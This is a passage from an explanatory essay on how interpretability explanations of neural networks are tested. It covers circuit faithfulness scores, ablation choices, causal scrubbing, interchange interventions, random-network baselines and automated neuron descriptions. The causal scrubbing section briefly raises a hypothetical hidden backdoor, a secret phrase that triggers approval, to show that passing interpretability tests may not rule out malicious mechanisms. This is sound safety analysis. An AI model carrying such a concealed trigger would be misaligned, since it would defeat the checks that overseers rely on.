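The researchers studied six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions, in five models. For each prompt, they took the top 10% of components, ranked by a version of integrated gradients that scores internal signals instead of inputs. A task's circuit was the set of components in the top 10% for at least half of its 1,000 prompts. For most tasks, ablating this circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same mix of heads and MLPs. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered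 accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. With a different ranking method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits overlapped heavily, mainly because they contained the same MLPs.

Such a circuit shows that the task needs certain general-purpose components, but it reveals little about how the model does this task rather than another. The circuits also depended on the choice of method more than one would hope. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56%.

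Dividing the network into neurons gave the opposite result. Ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's, so these circuits were task-specific. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of the prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt. A circuit of whole components is consistent across a task's prompts but contains little that is specific to the task, while a circuit of neurons may describe little beyond a single prompt.

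### The same task on other prompts

Every score so far is an average over chosen prompts, and averages can hide large differences. Miller and colleagues tested the indirect object circuit on individual prompts. It recovered far less of the logit difference on some than on others, and in a few outliers it recovered tens of thousands of per cent. It also did systematically better when the repeated name came first in the opening clause than when it came second. The circuit matches the model on average partly because results above 100% cancel out results below it.

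In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) examined whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another version of the same task. The versions differed in sentence structure, the number of people or objects, or the kind of words. For 136 pairs of versions across three models, they found a circuit for each version using 5% of the edges, then tested each circuit on the other version. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the circuit found on that version by more than the noise in the test.

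| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 |
| Only one circuit transfers | 86 |
| Neither circuit transfers | 7 |

Some of the drops were large. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to say what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Reporting 0.93 as the faithfulness of "the circuit for this task" would imply a much wider scope than the evidence supports.

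Adding more varied prompts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed the box questions with addition problems in equal parts and found a single circuit for the mixture in Llama 3.1 8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as that of the separate circuits. Yet the separate circuits were nearly useless on each other's task, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, 28% with both, and 2% with neither. The method had combined two mechanisms into one circuit, which could not be seen from the faithfulness scores of the mixed circuit.

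They propose grouping prompts by which edges seem to matter for each, then finding a circuit for every group. This separated mixed tasks cleanly. It also separated the two versions in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, although the resulting circuits had clearly distinct roles in only four. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones.

But two circuits can also look different and do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and should continue with "D". They drew the words from frequency bands, from rare to common, and found 75 circuits in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits from different bands shared slightly fewer edges than circuits from the same band, but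 even repeated searches on the same band gave circuits with many different edges. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38% within a band and 37% between bands.

The edges that seemed specific to one band helped nearly as much on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In the largest model, though, circuits transferred better from rarer words to common ones (92% accuracy) than from common words to rarer ones (72%). Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words, which contained most of the edges in the others.

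The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Changing the position of an object or adding a person to a sentence may well require different processing, whereas copying a rare word is the same task as copying a common one. The studies also use different standards for a successful transfer, and Rai and colleagues might well have counted the drop to 72% as a failure. Comparing lists of edges isn't enough to decide whether two prompts use the same mechanism, so researchers have to run each circuit on the other's prompts.

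### What the ablation leaves in place

The score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues identify six choices:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace components, single edges or whole paths
- what value to put in their place
- which word positions to change
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
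- whether to change the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

For the indirect object circuit, the original procedure gave 87%. Other reasonable procedures gave results from below 0%, where the circuit prefers the wrong name, to above 100%. The procedure that most closely matches the proposed circuit, replacing single edges at the specified word positions, gave a median well above 100%. Averaging the logit differences before computing a percentage gave lower scores than computing a percentage for each prompt and averaging those. Miller and colleagues suggest that a different procedure might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit.

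Bayat Makou and colleagues found an even larger effect in their copying task. Some evaluations keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes at least one of them. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own edges.

Some of these choices are mistakes. If the proposed circuit is a set of edges, for example, the test should ablate edges. Other choices change what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose program they know. It computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its signal with the one from another input therefore changes nothing, so by that test the edge isn't part of the circuit. Replacing the signal with zero removes the positions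 and breaks the program, so by that test the edge is part of the circuit. Both results are valid, because only the second test includes the positions in what the circuit has to explain.

The same applies to indirect objects. Averages over sentences with other names preserve the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to explain which name. With zeros, it would also have to explain why the model produces a name at all. Mueller and colleagues make the related point that if the replacement input swaps one of the names for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than over the other name in the sentence.

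### When the score favours the worse circuit

Even when the procedure and circuit size are fixed, the score may not select the better of two circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits on four tasks, including indirect objects, whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Their faithfulness score measured how closely the circuit's probabilities for all possible next words matched the model's on one set of 100 prompts. They then checked on 100 other prompts how often the circuit's top answer agreed with the model's or, for a task that involves completing a range of years, whether the answer was valid. In both tests, they replaced the signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts.

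They ran four automated search methods 30 times each on every task and compared the circuits each method found. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with worse behaviour had the better faithfulness score. When they used zeros to compute the faithfulness score and left the second test unchanged, the figure rose to between 38% and 44%.

Most of these errors had little effect. With signals from other prompts, the preferred circuit's answers were on average 0.9 to 2 percentage points worse. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three different replacements, so one point corresponds to about three of 300 runs, and chance probably explains some of the reversals. They found larger losses when they made circuits by swapping parts of the known ones. Among these circuits, 333 of 2,879 wrong choices led to a loss of at least five points.

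Their explanation is that ablation changes the conditions under which the remaining components work. Components in the circuit still receive input from outside the circuit, but that input now comes from another prompt. One circuit may work better with this input than another without being closer to what the model normally does. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ordered wrongly on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they tried restoring up to 50 combinations of the original signals outside the circuits, looking for one that corrected the order on both sets. They found one for 96 pairs. For 60 of these, restoring the smallest amount they tried, typically 17 connections, was enough.

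This is good evidence that a few outside signals can determine which circuit looks more faithful, but weaker evidence that the score selected the wrong mechanism. The standard for the better circuit was itself measured with signals from other prompts, so the study mostly compares one ablation-based measure with another. One measure uses all the probabilities and the other only the top answer, so they would sometimes disagree even about good circuits. The standard can also be weak. On a task that involves completing documentation for Python code, the circuit that earlier researchers had found agreed with the model only 34% of the time. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism, and that restored signals may supply information the circuit wouldn't compute by itself.

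A small difference in faithfulness is a poor reason to choose one circuit over another. The evidence is stronger if the same circuit scores higher under several kinds of ablation and on a second set of prompts, though Geng and colleagues found cases in which the worse circuit scored higher on three different measures.

### Stating a partial claim

Nobody expects a circuit of a few dozen heads to explain everything about a behaviour, and a partial account can be worth having. But a reader can only judge how much it explains if the researchers state the behaviour, the prompts, the size, the ablation and what remains unexplained. For the indirect object circuit, the claim would look like this:

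| What to state | Indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Scoring the indirect object above the subject, given that a name comes next |
| Prompts | 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects |
| Size | 26 attention heads at particular word positions, plus all 12 MLPs |
| Ablation | Every other head and position replaced with its average over sentences with three different names |
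| Remainder | 13% of the average logit difference, gaps of up to 87% after the worst removals found, and the role of the MLPs |

A shortfall of 13% could mean that the circuit falls slightly short on every prompt, or that it works perfectly on most prompts and fails completely on the rest. Someone who wants to rely on the circuit for a particular kind of sentence needs to know which, so researchers should report how much the shortfall varies across prompts and describe the prompts on which the circuit does worst.

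## Testing claims about what the parts compute

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests which parts matter, but not what they compute. If the heads thought to detect a repeated name in GPT-2 small actually detected something else, the indirect object circuit would still recover 87% of the logit difference, because that score doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the heads. To check an interpretation, researchers can replace a part's signal with one it produces for a different input, chosen so that the two signals mean the same thing according to the interpretation. If the interpretation is right, the network should work as well as before.

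### Swapping signals that should be equivalent

In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced a general procedure of this kind in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph of what the researchers think it computes, and a mapping that links each node of the simpler graph to a part of the network.

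Take a network that decides on loans. The hypothesis is that part A checks income, part B checks repayment history, part D approves applicants who pass both checks, and nothing else matters. Causal scrubbing then works as follows:

1. Pick a random applicant as the reference. The correct decision for this applicant is the one that counts at the end.
2. For A, pick another random applicant with the same result on the income check. For B, separately pick one with the same result on the repayment check.
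3. Run A with the income of the applicant picked for it, but take everything else A receives from a random applicant. Do the same for B with repayment history.
4. Give D the signals from A and B, and take its other inputs from yet another random applicant.
5. Compare D's output with the correct decision for the reference applicant, and average the loss over many repetitions.

The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions and is largest for confident mistakes. In a deeper network, the procedure works backwards from the output in the same way and picks new inputs at every step. The parts of the scrubbed network therefore run on many different inputs, which have in common only what is important under the hypothesis.

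Chan and colleagues summarise the result as the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the network's normal loss, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly reassigning its outputs to other inputs. A perfect hypothesis recovers 100%, and a hypothesis that the outputs are unrelated to the inputs recovers 0%.

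### Brackets and repeated surnames

Chan and colleagues first tested a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. Earlier work had suggested that two heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A third head seemed to check that opening brackets never outnumber closing ones when counted from the right.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
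|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads compare the numbers, a third checks the order | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| As above, but the two heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with details of how all three heads get their information | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Outputs unrelated to inputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

Recovering 72% of the loss sounds like a good result for the detailed hypothesis. But 26% of the strings are balanced, so someone who ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of

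$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573,$$

which is less than half of 1.22. By the formula, this constant guess recovers 87% of the loss. Shuffling makes a very easy baseline here, because the network is almost always confident and so pays a heavy penalty when its outputs go with the wrong strings. That confidence also raises the scrubbed network's loss. Its accuracy of 82% is still better than the 74% that someone would get by always answering "unbalanced", so the detailed hypothesis does capture something.

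The second test concerned induction heads, which help a language model continue repeated text. If "Mr. Dursley" appears earlier in a passage, these heads help the model continue "Mrs. Durs" with "ley". In a two-layer model without MLPs, replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Chan and colleagues scored each hypothesis by the percentage of this 0.053 increase it avoided, so these scores aren't comparable with those for the brackets.

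In the usual account, a head in the first layer marks each piece of text with the piece before it. When the current piece is "urs", the induction head looks for a piece marked "urs" and copies that piece, "ley". Chan and colleagues scrubbed one claim at a time, and the claim about what the head looks for scored 51%, the claim about the marks 79%, and the claim about what it copies 90%. When they scrubbed all three together, the score was only 35%.

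They then revised the hypothesis several times. Including the average effect of the other first-layer heads raised the score to 62%, and letting the induction heads use the last three pieces of text raised it to 76%. Leaving several first-layer heads unscrubbed raised it to 91%, but this version didn't specify what those heads do. Chan and colleagues replaced it with more specific claims, and the score fell to 86%. It rose to 89% after they allowed for unusual behaviour around quotation marks and a few common words.

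### Vague hypotheses permit fewer swaps

The 91% version scored highest partly because it permitted fewer replacements. Similarly, in the loan network, researchers testing only whether A carries information about income may swap A's signal only between applicants with the same income. To test whether A checks that income is sufficient, they may swap the signal between any two applicants on the same side of the threshold. The vaguer hypothesis passes more easily because each additional swap is another chance for the loss to rise.

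As an extreme case, Chan and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the whole bracket network computes whether a string is balanced. This hypothesis permits swapping outputs only between strings with the same correct answer, and it recovers 100% of the loss.

Chan and colleagues prefer specific hypotheses, other things being equal, but have not settled on a way to reward them. They suggest a budget for how much a hypothesis may restrict the random choice of replacements. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely incomes, half of them sufficient. Requiring a replacement with exactly the same income uses 10 bits of the budget, while requiring only the same result on the income check uses 1 bit.

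*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the procedure on small hand-built graphs whose workings the researchers know. The procedure worked well on a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order. When the researchers scrubbed the graph under all 24 possible orders, the loss generally rose with the number of wrong steps in the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing worked less well on a graph that compares two digits. One hypothesis described a different calculation that gives the same answers for the digits 1 to 9, and its scrubbed loss was 0, the same as the correct description's. The hypothesis treated the whole calculation as a single node, so scrubbing could check only which output followed from which input. Similarly, scrubbing can't distinguish two sorting algorithms unless the hypothesis includes their intermediate steps.

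This matters more when the alternative calculation could be harmful. *Practical Pitfalls* warns that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". For example, a part of the loan network might fit the description "approves applicants who pass both checks" on all the test data, but also approve anyone who enters a secret phrase.

### How false hypotheses pass

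A hypothesis can also pass when it is wrong about which output follows from which input. In one example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the task is XOR, where the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The network returns the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it returns the second. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and picks the first at random.

| Input | Correct answer | Network's answer | Network's loss | Average loss after scrubbing |
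|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average loss is 0.5 before and after scrubbing, because scrubbing helps the network on two inputs and hurts it on the other two. This network is no better than chance, but the same cancellation can happen in better networks. In another example, a network adds up several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2, so its answers are always off by 2. The false hypothesis is that the network ignores the last number. Replacing that number at random gives an error of 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time, and 2 otherwise. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

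A developer of causal scrubbing replied in a comment on the post that people should think of the procedure as computing a prediction that follows from the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, all the permitted swaps together won't change the average loss. A change in the average loss counts against the hypothesis, but the absence of a change doesn't establish it, because a correct prediction can also follow from a false hypothesis.

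Cancellation is easy to detect from the losses on individual examples, each of which changes by 0.5 in the XOR case. Researchers can also compare the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the original's, although commenters disagreed about whether this is too strict. Someone who only wants to explain the average loss may not want to penalize a hypothesis for leaving out random noise. But a mechanism with no net effect on the test data could matter a lot on other data. The second consideration seems more important for a safety argument, since the model will receive inputs that nobody tested.

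A false hypothesis can also supply information that the network can't compute. Chan and colleagues imagine a network that has to output one bit of a number's hash, which it can't compute. In easy rounds it guesses, and in hard rounds, where mistakes are heavily penalized, it declines to answer. The false hypothesis is that it answers correctly in hard rounds. Scrubbing then replaces half of the hard rounds with easy rounds in which the network happened to guess the required bit. A correct answer in a hard round is worth 10 points, so the average score in those rounds rises from 0 to 5.

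More specific hypotheses are usually harder to pass, but not always. One hypothesis about the bracket network recovered 77% of the loss. When Chan and colleagues made it more specific by splitting a signal into several terms and drawing each from a different string, it recovered 84%. They consider the improvement illegitimate, because mixing the strings only diluted signals that the hypothesis had described wrongly. They propose letting an adversary add restrictions to the hypothesis, such as requiring all the terms to come from one string. If that changes the score much, the original hypothesis left out something important. They don't yet know how to handle an adversary who divides the network's computation in a way that is incompatible with the hypothesis.

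### Swaps that should change the answer

While scrubbing uses replacements that should not change the model's answer, researchers can also test a claim by predicting how a replacement will change it. Geiger and colleagues developed tests of this second kind as part of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a more complicated system.

Suppose the loan network approves only applicants who pass both checks. The first applicant has too little income but a clean repayment history, and the second has enough income but a poor history, so the network rejects both. We then run the network on the first applicant, but replace part A's signal with its signal from the second. If A checks income, the network should treat the first applicant as having enough income and approve the loan. This test, called an interchange intervention, is demanding because merely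 disrupting the network would be unlikely to produce an approval that neither applicant would normally get.

The researchers run many such interventions on both the network and the proposed algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions for which the two give the same output.

A network may not store the result of the income check in one convenient place, because the information can be spread over many neurons. The researchers therefore use a reversible mapping $\phi$ that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ in new coordinates. They swap the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable, then convert back:

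$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{first}}), \phi(h_{\text{second}}))\big).$$

Researchers train the mapping $\phi$ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, so the proposed algorithm influences the mapping used to test it. Geiger and colleagues limited this influence by allowing only rotations and similar linear mappings.

### When the mapping does the work

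Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They prove that, under five assumptions, some mapping gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The assumptions are that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- every layer preserves enough information to identify the input
- some setting of each layer produces each possible output
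- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task

Roughly, the match is possible because a flexible enough mapping can recover the input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After the swap, it can produce activations that make the rest of the network give the output the algorithm requires. The mapping then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

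Therefore, if any mapping is allowed, the statement that a network implements a particular algorithm is almost as uninformative as the tautology about the rejected loan. Someone who already knows that the network solves the task and that the other assumptions hold learns 0 bits from it.

The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, not that anyone could find it or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained mappings and tested them on held-out inputs. For a network that judges whether pairs of vectors are equal, linear mappings were less accurate in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored the relevant variables. But flexible mappings were nearly perfect in every layer, and they exceeded 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

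For the task of identifying indirect objects, Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the two smallest never learned the task. Yet flexible mappings reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, none of which can do the task.

In the largest model, an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model had learned the task, so its score is mostly evidence about the mapping itself. A linear mapping's score is evidence about the model, because it rose as the model improved at the task and approached perfect only at the end.

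In practice, flexible mappings didn't match every algorithm. One algorithm for the equality task, which stores the first vector, scored about 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think a larger mapping would have succeeded. If they are right, a high score can rule something out only when the mapping's size is limited.

Researchers should therefore count the mapping's flexibility as part of the explanation's complexity, for example by including the mapping in the explanation's description length. At a minimum, they can report the accuracy for mappings of increasing complexity. Always using linear mappings would be simpler, but it assumes that networks store all information linearly, and there is good evidence that they don't. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the mapping should be.

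### Many explanations that all pass

Even under strict rules, many different explanations of the same network can get perfect scores. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, it was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that each still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates that fitted their activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid labellings, for a total of 45,543.

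They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places where the network might carry them out. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both algorithms had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

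Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Some of these explanations presumably differ by only a connection or two, so the counts exaggerate the disagreement. The networks also had more neurons than they needed, and the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on up to four logic gates at once. But they found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody knows whether explanations of language models are as ambiguous, because such a search would be impossible there.

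The ambiguity doesn't matter if every surviving explanation of a network predicts the same thing about the inputs someone cares about. Similarly, physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics and get identical predictions. But explanations that agree on the tested inputs can disagree on other inputs. Picking one of 45,543 explanations adds about 15.5 bits of content, and a test that all of them pass provides no support for those bits.

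Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always identify a single circuit. When each of two heads can compensate for the other, the two one-head circuits are equally small and equally faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that, in a case like this, switching off one head at a time in the full network rules out both one-head circuits, leaving only the two-head circuit.

### Random networks and rival hypotheses

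*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The paper argues that researchers should check methods for explaining AI models in a similar way, by running the whole analysis on networks with random weights, which can't contain a learned mechanism, and seeing whether it still finds one.

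Let $T$ be the explanation's score on the trained network, and let $T_1, \dots, T_B$ be the scores that the same method gets on $B$ random networks. The comparison gives a p-value,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1},$$

where $\#$ counts the random networks that score at least as well. If 30 out of 100 do, $p$ is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the score is unremarkable. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, provided that the trained network beats them all.

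The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's internal signals. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but they were not significantly better in any layer than probes on randomly initialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers outperformed those on the random copies. Much of the information was already in the words themselves, and the random layers preserved it.

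Different random baselines test different claims. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from a small language model's representations of their names. The baseline kept the trained word representations and randomised only the layers above them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the word representations, and by the end of the network they were clearly better than the random ones. The evidence therefore supports a modest claim about what the trained layers add. A comparison with guessing would have exaggerated their contribution.

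The eight-layer mapping for indirect objects would have failed the same check, because randomly initialised models scored as well with it as the trained one did, but the linear mapping would probably have passed.

Beating a random network is still a weak test, because it doesn't show which of two explanations of a trained network is right. The paper therefore recommends that researchers test their explanation against explicit rivals and report which rivals they couldn't rule out. They should also report which interventions they tried, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. Dropping some interventions can't make a perfect explanation more certain, because every explanation that passes the full set also passes the smaller one.

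The bracket network shows why it is important to test rival hypotheses. The hypothesis that two heads only compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets recovered 88% of the loss, and that figure alone did not show that the hypothesis was incomplete. The omission became clear only when Chan and colleagues tested a rival hypothesis, that the heads also check the first bracket, and it recovered 93%.

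## Explanations in words

Researchers can also describe part of a network in an ordinary sentence, such as "this neuron fires on text about Colorado". A neuron fires, or activates, when its output is far from zero. Large models have too many neurons for people to describe, so a language model usually writes the descriptions after reading the passages that activated each neuron most. These descriptions are easy to read but imprecise. "Text about Colorado" may or may not include a passage about skiing in Aspen, so researchers have to turn the description into predictions of when the neuron will fire before they can check it.

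### Detection and simulation

Researchers usually test a neuron's description by giving it to another language model, which has no access to the neuron itself. In a detection test, the model picks out the passages from a set that should activate the neuron. In a simulation test, it predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token (a word or word fragment), and the score is usually the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

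*Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of models that let only a few neurons be active at once, uses a typical detection test. GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron, then uses only that description to predict which of 20 other texts activate it. Half of them do, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Averaged over 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini was right for 86.6% of the texts. This was 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies about 61% for that model.

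To see what such a score rewards, suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 passages, and we compare three descriptions of it.

| Description | Firings caught | Firings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on text about places | 95 | 5 | 905 |
| Fires on Colorado | 40 | 60 | 2 |
| Never fires | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The description about places catches most of the firings (high recall), but only 9.5% of the passages it picks out activate the neuron (low precision). The Colorado description has a precision of 95% but misses most of the firings. The description "never fires" is correct for 99% of all passages, so detection tests include a large share of activating passages. "Never fires" scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of activating and silent passages.

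The researchers' choice of passages determines which of the other two descriptions does better. Suppose the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly all mention Colorado.

| Passages in the test (half activating, half silent) | "Places" | "Colorado" |
|---|---|---|
| Random activating, random silent | 93% | 70% |
| Strongest activating, random silent | 95% | 100% |
| Random activating, silent ones about places | 47.5% | 70% |

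Testing only the strongest activations makes the narrow description score too high, because the 60 activations it misses are all among the weaker ones. The vague description scores too high when the passages without activations are chosen at random, because few of them are about places and so few can produce a false positive. *Sparse Transformer* picks activating texts in proportion to their strength, which brings its test somewhat closer to the second row.

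The research group EleutherAI tests descriptions of a feature on texts sampled from different deciles of activation strength, plus twenty random texts that don't activate it. This sample includes weaker activations, but a vague description can still be enough to tell the activating texts from the random ones. EleutherAI also finds that simulation is biased towards recall. If a feature responds to the word "stop" only in some contexts, a simulator given a broad description can mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are all exactly double the true activations get a perfect score.

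Some vagueness comes from giving each neuron only one description. *NeuronScope* (2026) points out that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single sentence covering all of them tends to be too general. Its program starts with broad descriptions that favour recall and splits them into separate meanings. It then revises each one against the neuron's activations to improve precision. The resulting explanation is longer, but a list such as "Colorado, ski resorts and desert towns" could cover most of a neuron's firings without 905 false alarms.

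A description of a feature can score well even if the network hasn't learned anything worth describing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) scored descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal signals as a few active features. The scores were similar for trained transformers and ones with random weights. A feature that responds to a single word can be described accurately in either kind of network, so the paper recommends using random networks as a baseline and separately measuring how abstract the features are.

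Both tests also measure only when a neuron fires, not how its firing affects the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the output towards the word "John", whether the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. Even a description with perfect detection and simulation scores could leave out the neuron's effect, which someone would need to know to predict the model's answer.

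### Goodfire's neuron descriptions

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire published unusually strong results for neuron descriptions in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many MLP blocks, called experts, and runs only some of them on each token. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions.

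A judge model that read a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the passages where it did not fire were random text, and in the invented example even the description "text about places" scored 93% against such passages. The 95% accuracy shows that the descriptions are about the right kind of text, but it is weak evidence that they are specific.

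Their simulation test is more demanding. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions, and the simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This score depends mostly on the tokens where the neuron affects the model's predictions, whereas a plain correlation weights all tokens equally. The 73% figure applies to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

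They defend this narrow scope by showing that the loss rose by only 2.9% when they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts on every token. That is an average, so it doesn't rule out larger increases on a few unusual texts.

The agents' descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A vague description would probably fail this test, but a narrow one could pass it while missing much of what the neuron does. Tigges and colleagues sort each neuron's firings into modes, groups of contexts where it plays the same role. Most neurons have one mode or one that dominates, but a neuron for Colorado also has a rare tornado mode. A description that left out tornadoes could still pass the test if it led the model to write a paragraph full of Colorado place names.

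Critics have mainly questioned how far the results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) notes that all the sparsity figures come from one model and leave out its shared expert, which runs on every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a short, accurate description, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one predicted token.

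testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used and wants to see the methods tried on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposes a baseline: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. This seems right to me as a minimum, since the prompt is free.

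Cammarata's companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, drew more public criticism. Its working hypothesis is that researchers misread the evidence for hopelessly tangled neurons. A famous example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share. If so, "V shape" is a better description than "cats or cars", because it also predicts how the neuron responds to other V shapes.

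*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the October essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Both responded to the essay before the technical paper came out.

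### Text that has to rebuild an activation

A different approach is to require the text to contain enough information to reconstruct what it describes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic. Their method describes a model's whole residual stream at one layer and one token, which is a long list of numbers $h$. It uses two more language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

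1. The verbalizer receives $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor receives only this text and produces its own list of numbers, $\hat{h}$.
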